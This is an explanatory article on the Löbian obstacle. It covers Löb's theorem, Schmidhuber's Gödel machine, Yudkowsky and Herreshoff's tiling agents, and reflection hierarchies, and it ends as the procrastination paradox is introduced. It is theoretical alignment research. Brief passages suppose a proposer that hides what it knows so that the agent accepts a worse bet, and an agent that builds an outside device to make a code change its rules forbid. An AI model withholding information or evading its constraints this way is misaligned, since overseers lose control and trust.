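# The Löbian obstacle: why proof-based agents cannot fully trust successors that reason as they do, and the research that followed

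## Self-modifying agents and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a problem for artificial agents that act only on mathematical proof and can rewrite their own code or build other agents. Before such an agent hands its work to a new version of itself, it needs some assurance that the new version will keep serving the same goal. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 appears to rule out that assurance whenever the new version reasons with the same logic as the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where most of the later work on it took place. The problem belongs to what MIRI calls agent foundations, research on the basic theory of how agents reason and decide, done in the hope of making advanced AI reliable.

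LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, introduces the problem with an imaginary AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that takes an action only if it can show that the consequences will be good on balance. One possible action is to build Deep Thought 2.0, which is better at deduction. The consequences would depend mostly on what Deep Thought 2.0 then decides to do, and Deep Thought 1.0 cannot work out those decisions beforehand (if it could, it would have little use for a better reasoner). It therefore has to argue in general terms. It can check that its successor (the literature's term for an agent that another agent builds or turns itself into) has the same goal and takes only actions it has deduced to be good. To complete the argument, it would also need to know that the successor's deductions are reliable, and the argument breaks down at this step.

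The agent is an idealisation. It has a goal, a set of possible actions and a fixed logical system, and it performs an action only after proving in that system that the action achieves the goal. One reader of LaVictoire's notes complained that nothing in AI or cognitive science suggests that agents work this way. Answering a similar question, LaVictoire said that researchers start with deterministic objects inside formal systems because they can prove theorems about them, and compared this to looking under the streetlight before going out into the dark. They are betting that much of what they find will still hold when randomness and limited computing power are added. LaVictoire's evidence for this includes a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

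Self-reference is a more specific reason for borrowing from logicians, who have studied formal systems that describe themselves since Kurt Gödel's work of 1931. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced LaVictoire's notes, Löb's theorem illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent does this when it reasons about a copy of itself.

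### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave a detailed design for a machine that rewrites its own software on the basis of a proof, ten years before the obstacle had a name. The machine's initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment by any ordinary method, such as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for success such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Software can in principle contain a full description of itself, since some programs can print their own source code.

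The proof searcher generates pairs, each with a candidate replacement program, called the "switchprog", and a proof. It looks for a proof of the target theorem, which is that switching to this switchprog now has higher utility than continuing with the current software. Once it finds one, the machine runs the switchprog, which may overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The proof only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to install is worth making whatever the exact utilities are.

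Searching all proofs in order of size would take time exponential in the size of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs small programs that generate proofs, and gives each program w a share of the time proportional to a prior probability P(w). If w would find the proof in f(k) steps, where k measures the difficulty of the task, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f(k). The constant is about 1/P(w), which grows exponentially with the length of w under the prior Schmidhuber suggests, so the guarantee is much weaker in practice than in theory.

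The alternative to switching is to keep searching, so the target theorem already compares the switchprog with everything the searcher might have found later. From this Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, relative to its utility function and initial way of searching. The machine must pass up any improvement it cannot prove to be one. This does not trouble Schmidhuber, who argues that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That seems too quick, since people often adopt unproved improvements, but passing them up only limits the machine's power and does not threaten its goal. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and large language models makes it worth revisiting self-modifying systems that require a proof for each modification.

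One of the frequently asked questions Schmidhuber answers is what prevents a later rewrite from doing damage. He answers that the machine makes its first change only after proving that the change is useful, and that this proof must account for all the later changes the first one sets up, so a proof at one level also covers all the levels above it.

Suppose the machine considers switching to a slightly modified proof searcher. The value of the change depends on the rewrites that the modified searcher will later approve, and the natural argument in their favour is that it will approve only rewrites it has proved useful. To complete that argument, the machine must prove that what the modified searcher proves is true. This objection to Gödel machines appears in a MIRI paper quoted in the discussion of LaVictoire's notes. Schmidhuber's assumption of consistency does not supply this proof, because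 he makes it from outside the machine, which can reason only from its axioms.

### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, axioms, and rules for deriving sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms give elementary facts about zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property the language can express, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The main rule is modus ponens, which lets us derive B from A and "if A then B". The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves the sentence φ.

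Sentences of PA are about numbers, so to express claims about proofs, Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number. Graham Priest remarks in Inference (2021) that this should surprise nobody now that computers store programs as strings of 0s and 1s. A computer can calculate whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code number m. PA can reproduce the calculation, so it proves either that n codes such a proof or that it does not, whichever is true.

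So "some number codes a proof of φ" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, and □φ abbreviates it. Written out in full, the sentence is huge because it has to contain a numerical encoding of all PA's axioms and rules (Yudkowsky, 2020, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) also uses □_k φ, which means that φ has a proof of at most k characters.

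A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1, because it proves 0 ≠ 1 and every sentence follows from a contradiction. So the arithmetical sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses PA's consistency.

Nearly everyone who works with PA believes it is sound, but an agent that acts only on PA proofs can use that belief only as far as PA can prove it. If the agent has a PA proof of φ, it can repeat the proof and conclude φ. But an agent that is about to build a successor has not seen the successor's proofs, and may never see them. It therefore needs to prove in advance that "if φ is provable, then φ", or □φ → φ, for every φ on which the successor might act. Logicians call the collection of all such statements the soundness schema, or a reflection principle.

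One can accept every proof one is shown without asserting the schema. Take the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves this statement for each particular number n, by calculation, but does not prove that the statement holds for all n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses the same formula to show that a proof of each instance does not guarantee a proof of the generalisation.

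### What Gödel and Löb proved

The missing generalisation is PA's own consistency, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In general, no consistent system proves its own consistency if a computer can recognise its axioms and it is strong enough to carry out elementary reasoning about its own proofs. Gödel's argument starts from a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G is in effect the statement that G is unprovable. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G. The proof of this is simple enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves ¬□(0 = 1) → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would prove ¬□G, and therefore G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

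A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, as the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out. Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA gives a stronger system that trivially proves PA consistent but does not prove its own consistency. Adding the opposite axiom, □(0 = 1), to PA instead also gives a consistent system (if PA is consistent), since a contradiction would give a PA proof of ¬□(0 = 1). But this system is unsound, because the added axiom is false. An agent using this logic would never contradict itself but would still believe something false, so the argument about successors needs soundness, not just consistency.

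Löb's theorem deals with soundness one sentence at a time. It began as the answer to a puzzle that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence denies its own provability; Henkin asked about a sentence H that asserts it, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Nothing obvious decides the matter, for H is true if it is provable and false if it is not. Löb showed three years later that it is provable, by way of a general result:

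> If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, since a conditional with a provable conclusion is provable whatever its premise. PA therefore proves "if φ is provable, then φ" exactly when it proves φ. Priest stresses that if the axioms are sound, all the other instances are also true, though PA does not prove them. Yudkowsky gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A proof in PA that "if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would be enough to prove the conjecture itself.

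### The proof

The proof of Löb's theorem follows the pattern of an old joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa ...". Suppose S is true. Then, by the definition of S, if S is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that S is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

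Logicians call this Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942. Most of them blame the unrestricted use of the word "true". The paradox cannot arise in this form in PA because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. But □ does express provability, and Löb's proof uses "provable" where the joke uses "true". The joke also infers what S asserts from "S is true". The corresponding step from □φ to φ is not justified in general, so the theorem takes □φ → φ as a hypothesis.

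For the rest, the proof needs three facts about □. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a more complicated set in 1939, and Löb simplified it into what are now the standard provability conditions:

- P1: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- P2: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- P3: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof of φ has some code number n, and PA can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. P2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as a last line by modus ponens, and PA can prove that this always works. P3 holds because the argument for P1 can be formalised within PA, so PA itself proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. The formalisation takes about a dozen tedious pages.

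The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. PA has no expression for "this sentence", but Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a way to construct L. For any formula θ(x) with one free variable, let e be the function that takes the code number of θ to the code number of the sentence obtained by substituting θ's own code number for x. A computer can calculate e, so PA can express it. Now let C(x) be any property of code numbers that PA can express, let β(x) be the formula C(e(x)), and let L be the sentence obtained by substituting β's own code number for x in β. Then L states that the number e(code of β) has property C. By the definition of e, that number is the code number of L, so L states that its own code number has property C.

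For Löb's theorem, C is the property of being the code of a sentence whose provability implies φ. L then reads "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. PA also proves each of the following lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by P2 again.
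6. □L → □□L, by P3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the hypothesis.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 do not use the hypothesis, so for any φ, even an absurd one, PA proves that if L is provable then so is φ. This is harmless without a step from the provability of φ to φ. Line 8 adds that step, and the rest of the proof is the Santa Claus argument.

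This whole argument can be formalised in PA, so PA proves a formal version of the theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that this principle, together with P2, modus ponens and the rule that □ can be put in front of any theorem, generates every general law of provability in PA that combines □ with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting system GL, after Gödel and Löb.

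The proof works for any system that satisfies P1 to P3 and the diagonal lemma, so replacing PA with set theory does not help. Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom does not help either, because the theorem also applies to the enlarged system. One reader of LaVictoire's notes suggested that the agent might assume its own decisions are reliable. LaVictoire answered that a system which assumes its own consistency, with that assumption included in the system, is inconsistent. Another reader pointed out a milder reading of the proposal, in which the agent keeps its old axioms and acts whenever it can prove "if my system is consistent, this action is good". This avoids the contradiction, but the second reader thought it would still not let an agent approve a successor with a stronger logic.

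As a more drastic escape, Priest describes systems of arithmetic that prove every instance of □φ → φ and in which the proof of Löb's theorem fails. These systems prove some contradictions, but avoid proving every statement by giving up modus ponens for the ordinary mathematical "if". Priest finds them attractive because they prove all the truths of arithmetic. They look much less attractive for an agent that acts on proofs, because it could prove both that an action achieves its goal and that the action does not.

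### If PA vouched for a single falsehood

Suppose PA proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". This seems safe, because the statement applies only if 0 = 1 has a proof, and nobody expects to find one.

In this case L is the sentence "if L is provable, then 0 = 1". By lines 1 to 7, PA proves that if L is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. With the supposition, it follows that PA proves that if L is provable, then 0 = 1. This is L itself, so PA proves L. By P1, PA also proves that L is provable, and therefore PA proves 0 = 1.

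Because PA proves 0 ≠ 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in PA to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's. If PA proved this sentence, it would prove 0 = 1 as well as 0 ≠ 1, and therefore every other sentence. An agent that acts on PA's proofs could then prove that any action, including switching itself off, achieves the goal.

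## How the theorem blocks trust in a similar successor

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. In their October 2013 report, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what this means for an agent that wants to build another agent. They start from a world with fixed rules that the agent fully knows, and a goal G that each outcome either meets or fails to meet. In one example, the world has two registers, each holding one number, and the goal is for the numbers to sum to 8 and multiply to 12. An agent can meet this goal by writing 2 and 6, once it has proved that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

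### The parent's argument

The agent could also build a second agent and leave the registers to it. The parent is A1 and the child is A0, with the numbers counting down to the last agent in the line. A1 reasons in a logic T1 and A0 in a logic T0. A0's code searches for an action together with a proof in T0 that the action leads either to G or to the null outcome ∅, in which nothing important happens. If the search fails, A0 does nothing, and the result is ∅.

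Before building A0, A1 has to prove that doing so leads to G or ∅. The natural argument runs as follows:

1. If A0 takes an action, then T0 proves that this action leads to G or ∅.
2. For every action open to A0, if T0 proves that the action leads to G or ∅, then it does.
3. So every action that A0 takes leads to G or ∅.
4. If A0 takes no action, the result is ∅.
5. So building A0 leads to G or ∅.

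A1 can prove lines 1 and 4 by reading A0's code, and lines 3 and 5 follow by ordinary logic. Line 2, the step from "A0 proved it" to "it is true", is the soundness schema for T0, limited to statements about A0's actions. A1 cannot establish it by reading the code.

Suppose both agents reason in PA. Line 2 then covers every pair of numbers that A0 might write, including pairs that fail. For example, 3 and 4 multiply to 12 but sum to 7, not 8. PA disproves 3 + 4 = 8, just as it disproves 0 = 1, so even for this simple sum, PA could prove "if 3 + 4 = 8 is provable, then 3 + 4 = 8" only if it were inconsistent.

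In this example, A1 could instead build a child that adds and multiplies the two numbers itself and writes them only if their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A1 can prove that this child is safe, because the child acts on the result of a calculation and not on the existence of a proof. But this works only where the child can calculate the outcome of an action before taking it, and a child that may build further agents usually cannot.

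By Löb's theorem, if T0 and T1 are the same logic, A1 can prove line 2 for a given action only if it can already prove that the action leads to G or ∅. To prove line 2 for every action, A1 would first have to prove that every action open to A0 leads to G or ∅. A0's own proofs would then be unnecessary, and A1 could let it act at random. A proof-based agent can therefore apparently trust only successors whose logic is strictly weaker than its own, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

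*A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes a line of agents that can get less than the best possible payoff for this reason. Each agent in turn can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of −10, or continue. Continuing earns the nth agent 2⁻ⁿ plus the payoff from the next agent's choice, so the best policy is for all of them to continue forever. Each agent goes through a list of action-payoff pairs, from the highest payoff to the lowest, and takes the first action that PA proves is worth at least its listed payoff.

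Now suppose that the next agent will first check whether exploding is worth more than −10. Exploding is not worth more than that, so the check will fail and will not lead the next agent to explode. But the check would succeed if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The present agent therefore cannot prove that its successor will not explode, so it quits. If every agent instead checks continuing first, an argument using Löb's theorem shows that they all continue. Because this result depends on the order of the search, it is a poor basis for trust.

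### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

Line 1 of the parent's argument depends only on the check that A0 makes before acting, not on how A0 comes up with its actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore consider agents made of two parts, a proposer that need not be trusted and a small checker that verifies its proofs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) builds its version of the derivation on this design. The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation. The proposer receives the observation and returns another action, with a proof that the action's expected utility (the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs) is at least that of the default. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default, which can be to do nothing.

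Amin traces the pattern to LCF, Robin Milner's proof system of the 1970s, and suggests that language models can now serve as the proposers. Amin's example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while it runs. Each change needs a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The checker accepts a rule that gives a meaning to applying one number to others, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, because (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Amin keeps the kernel that checks the proofs independent of the system being modified, so the system never has to prove that the kernel's logic is sound.

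In this design, a bad proposer can do no worse than withhold good ideas as long as the agent relies on proofs, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. The agent loses this protection when it relies on probabilities. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and a bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The agent accepts because the bet is worth $30 on average. If the proposer knows that the coin has already landed tails and doesn't reveal it, the agent accepts a bet worth $10. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could extend their formalism to probabilities only crudely, by making the agent observe every uncertain quantity before it acts.

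Fallenstein and Soares's agent is easy to justify from the outside. It takes either the default action or one that its logic, T, proves is at least as good, so anyone who believes T's theorems can conclude that the agent does at least as well as the fallback policy. To approve a successor of the same design by this argument, the agent needs the soundness schema. If the successor also uses T, then by Löb's theorem T would have to prove that every action the successor could take is at least as good as the default. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the successor's fallback policy would then be the worst of all possible policies.

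They also find that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, besides being unable to approve a successor with the same axioms, has a problem because it keeps running as a Gödel machine by default. It cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, and if they were inconsistent, it might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that continuing to run will lead to the best possible result, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

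### Weaker logics down the line

A logic cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger logic can prove it. Let T+1 be the logic T plus T's soundness schema, which has an axiom for every formula φ(n) stating that, for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n). Let T+2 be T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1. An agent that uses T+2 can approve a child that uses T+1, because line 2 now concerns a weaker logic. That child can approve a grandchild that uses T, but the grandchild cannot approve a child of its own that uses T.

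Fallenstein and Soares start such a chain from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that begins seven levels above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times. They consider this solution unsatisfactory, though it may point to better ones.

A chain of successors that starts at an infinite level still ends. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite ones, called ordinals. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers, and larger ones such as ω + 1, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω follow it. The logic T+ω combines T+1, T+2 and all the other finite levels. An agent that uses T+ω can approve a child at any finite level, but it has to choose one. If it chooses level one million, the chain has at most a million further steps. An agent at T+(ω+1) can build a child at T+ω, which must then choose a finite level for its own child. The chain ends however high it begins, because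 every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. Starting at an infinite level only means that nobody can tell in advance how long the chain will be.

Every rewrite uses up a level, even one that only speeds up a subroutine. A million levels, or a hundred-digit number of them, might still be enough, since no physical machine needs infinitely many. But Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that does nothing as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. If the agent must justify this too, it will run out of levels over time, even if it never improves.

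Losing levels also means losing real mathematical theorems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with the Goodstein sequence, which starts from a number written in base 2, with its exponents in base 2 as well. Each step replaces every occurrence of the base with the next larger number, then subtracts 1. The number 4, for example, is 2². Replacing the 2s with 3s gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Changing the base to 4 gives 42, so the next number is 41, followed by 60 and 83. The sequence climbs for an immense time but eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 120 million digits.

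Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) sets out the argument, which replaces the base with ω at every step. The sequence from 4 then begins ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals strictly decrease and must come to an end.

PA can prove that the sequence from any particular number reaches 0, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove this for all starting numbers at once. PA+1 can, because its extra axioms include the statement that PA is 1-consistent, meaning that PA never proves that a search through the numbers will succeed when it won't. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) records that this statement is equivalent, over PA, to a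 slightly more general form of the theorem. Suppose an agent may run a program only after proving that the program always halts, and the program computes the Goodstein sequence from whatever number a user enters. A parent that uses PA+1 can run the program, but the child that uses PA cannot.

The limit on the chain is not just a product of labelling logics with ordinals. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from an earlier theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh about 2-consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if it is compatible with every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a computer can check the rest. No computer program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. (The theories must meet a modest minimum of strength, and a computer must be able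 to list the axioms of each.)

Endless sequences exist for weaker kinds of trust, such as sequences of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves the 1-consistency of the next. Albert Visser found a computable endless sequence in which each theory proves the full soundness schema for its successor, but these theories are not 1-consistent, so they prove some falsehoods. Anyone who uses a program to specify an endless line of agents must therefore accept either trust weaker than the full soundness schema or agents that reason from false axioms.

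### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derive the problem from three reasonable-looking requirements on a self-modifying agent. An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving up any one of them, but each option has a drawback.

The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires an agent to justify a successor without predicting its particular actions. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it would try to win. In the formal setting, the parent may make general statements about the child's actions, such as "every action the child takes has a valid proof behind it", but not specific ones, such as "the child will write 2 and 6".

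Without this principle, A1 could run A0's code in advance to check what it does, and would not need to know that A0's proofs are reliable. But as MIRI put it when presenting a 2015 report on the subject, an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are, and so would have little use for them.

The tiling principle requires that an agent be able to approve successors that are very similar to it and use the same decision rule. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its design intact most of the time, so an agent that cannot approve near-copies cannot make the most common kind of change. The principle also explains the interest in proof, because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent 1 per cent risk of corrupting the goal, the goal has about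 a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. An agent that gives up tiling has to keep its original code for ever or accept the descending chain.

The naturalistic principle is that an agent should treat itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world. Many formal models of AI do not follow this principle. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, stands outside its environment and assumes that its later versions will maximise expected utility. An agent that reasons about its own hardware and code as physical objects has to establish how its later versions will behave.

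Dropping the naturalistic principle easily removes the obstacle. A1 can then require a proof that an action in the outside world achieves G, but use a different test for changes to its own code. A code change passes if the new code will act only on proofs that its actions pass these same two tests. A1 can establish this by reading the new code, without having to conclude that what the new code proves is true.

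This approach requires a sharp boundary between the agent and the world, which no real machine has. A new processor starts as an object in the world and becomes part of the agent, so it is unclear which test applies to installing it. If the rules forbid some change to the code, the agent might build an outside device that makes the change for it. A self-improving AI might also spread itself over many computers, until no single machine corresponds to the agent in the model.

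### Two repairs that fail

The trouble comes from asking A1 to believe A0's proofs, so one might try to write that belief into the standard for action. An action is safe if it leads to G or ∅, and acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. In symbols, with A for "acceptable" and S for "safe", A(x) ↔ S(x) ∨ □A(x). The agent then takes any action that it can prove acceptable. If a child proves that an action is acceptable, the action is acceptable to the parent too, and one would expect every chain of such proofs to end in a proof that the action is safe.

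The repair fails because of its definition of acceptability. An action is defined as acceptable if it is safe or provably acceptable, so T proves □A(x) → A(x) for every action x. By Löb's theorem, T then proves A(x) for every x, so the condition S(x) has no effect. A(x) has become a version of Henkin's sentence. An agent with this standard would be willing to take any action, including writing 3 and 4 in the registers.

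Another attempt uses an endless sequence of logics T0, T1, T2 and so on. Each contains PA and the soundness schema for the next one, but no axiom about its own soundness. An agent that uses T0 builds a child that uses T1, which builds a child that uses T2. The numbers now go up with each generation, so they never run out.

The sequence fails because all its logics have the same form, so adding 1 to every index in a proof in T0 produces a proof in T1. T0 can prove this. The sentence 0 = 1 contains no index, so it stays the same, and T0 proves that if T0 proves 0 = 1, then T1 proves 0 = 1. T0 also proves, from its axiom about T1, that if T1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Together these give "if T0 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to a proof in T0 that T0 is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T0 is therefore inconsistent.

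A theorem that Łełyk and Walsh credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay shows how far this idea can work. There is a computable infinite sequence of sound extensions of PA, each of which proves that the next is consistent. But PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, the general statement that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. A repair of this kind must therefore prevent its theories from proving that the pattern continues for ever, as one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's working constructions does.

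### What a self-trusting reasoner should be able to do

Without the schema, an agent loses more than permission to build a similar agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) lists four kinds of trust that we would expect a rational machine to have, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report. The machine reasons in a system S and may perform a certain action once it verifies a sentence A.

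- *Naturalistic trust.* The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine should be able to act on the report. In fact it has to fetch the proof and check every line, though it knows how the check will turn out.
- *Reflective trust.* The machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out. The short proof ought to be enough.
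- *Reflectively coherent trust.* The machine proves that, for every number n, it can prove A(n). It ought then to be able to conclude that A(n) holds for every n.
- *Disjunctive trust.* The machine proves that either A is true or A is provable. Either way the action is justified, so the machine should be able to act.

Changing the rules so that □A permits any action that A permits solves the problem of naturalistic and reflective trust. The machine still does not infer A from □A, but it no longer has to do so before acting.

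The same change does not produce reflectively coherent trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a system could have this property as a matter of logic, so that whenever it proved "for every n, A(n) is provable", it also proved "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that this is impossible for any consistent system S that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list. The counterexample again takes A(n) to be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, this time in S. S can prove that every instance is provable, because either calculation verifies the instance or S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S were reflectively coherent, it would then prove its own consistency.

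Letting the machine act if it proves A, or □A, or □□A, and so on to any depth, does not solve the problem. The machine can still prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half, or any of the deeper statements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried a rule of this kind, and it failed because proving that a proof exists at some depth does not let the machine find out which depth. The machine also cannot safely delete every "it is provable that" from its theorems. PA proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. With the references to provability deleted, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

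Weaver points out that handing over the power to act is harder than any of these. A machine that uses an assistant has to accept one particular result, while a parent that builds an independent agent has to accept in advance every judgment the agent will ever make. One way to avoid this is to let the second agent think but not act, so that it remains an assistant. The corresponding restriction on self-modification would bar the machine from changing parts of its own code.

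Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed a technical success on this harder problem. They gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents, each able to justify building the next, in which the strength of the agents' logic never falls below a level fixed at the start. They did not claim to have explained how a rational agent should trust its own reasoning, and they described the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed.

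They also did not claim that the Löbian obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI. They used first-order logic because it has well-developed tools for self-reference, although it describes most real environments poorly. MIRI's presentation of the 2015 report likewise says real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but describes proof as the best formal model then available for reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms.

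## Systems that trust a copy of themselves, and the paradox of endless delay

The endless sequence of logics T0, T1, T2, ... is inconsistent because every logic has the same axiom about the next one. Herreshoff found that adding a small condition to the axiom, different for each logic, restores consistency. Agents can then approve successors forever without their logic becoming weaker than PA, but they have to believe something false.

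### Trust with a condition attached

Herreshoff's logics are T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on. Each T–n consists of PA and, for every formula φ, an axiom of this form:

> If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then, for every x, if T–(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Checking whether a particular number codes a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is a finite calculation. If ZF is consistent, no number does, so T–5, for example, proves that 5 does not code a contradiction. It then derives the soundness schema for T–6 from its axioms. An agent that uses T–5 can therefore approve a child that uses T–6, which can approve a grandchild that uses T–7.

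Without the condition, this would be the sequence that failed, because PA could prove that every logic in it proves the next one consistent, which would make all the logics inconsistent. With the condition, PA cannot prove this for every logic at once. It can check of each number individually that it does not code a contradiction in ZF, but the statement that no number does is equivalent to the consistency of ZF, which PA cannot prove.

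That blocks only one route to a contradiction. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives a consistency proof for a closely related sequence, and the same idea works for Herreshoff's. Suppose ZF were inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition fails for N, so T–N is no stronger than PA. T–(N–1) is then PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is the logic PA+1. T–(N–2) is PA+2, and so on back to T–0, which is PA+N. ZF proves that all these logics are consistent, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent".

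Suppose T–0 were inconsistent. ZF could prove this, since the contradiction can be checked line by line, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T–0 is too, and so are the later logics, because T–0 proves everything they prove.

The drawback is that every logic in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let Q be the sentence "some number codes a contradiction in ZF", and suppose PA proves that every T–n proves Q. Each T–n contains PA, so it proves that T–(n+1) proves Q. If n codes a contradiction in ZF, Q follows immediately. If it does not, the axiom of T–n leads from "T–(n+1) proves Q" to Q. T–n therefore proves Q. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that every T–n proves Q, then every T–n proves Q". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that every T–n proves Q, and so every T–n proves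 Q.

An agent that uses T–0 therefore expects its line of successors to reach some generation N at which the logic is plain PA and trust is no longer guaranteed. If ZF is consistent, there is no such generation. The agents will never correct this mistake, because each of them learns only that its own generation is not N.

### The button nobody presses

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 technical report, shows how a seemingly harmless false belief about set theory can make an agent fail completely at a practical goal.

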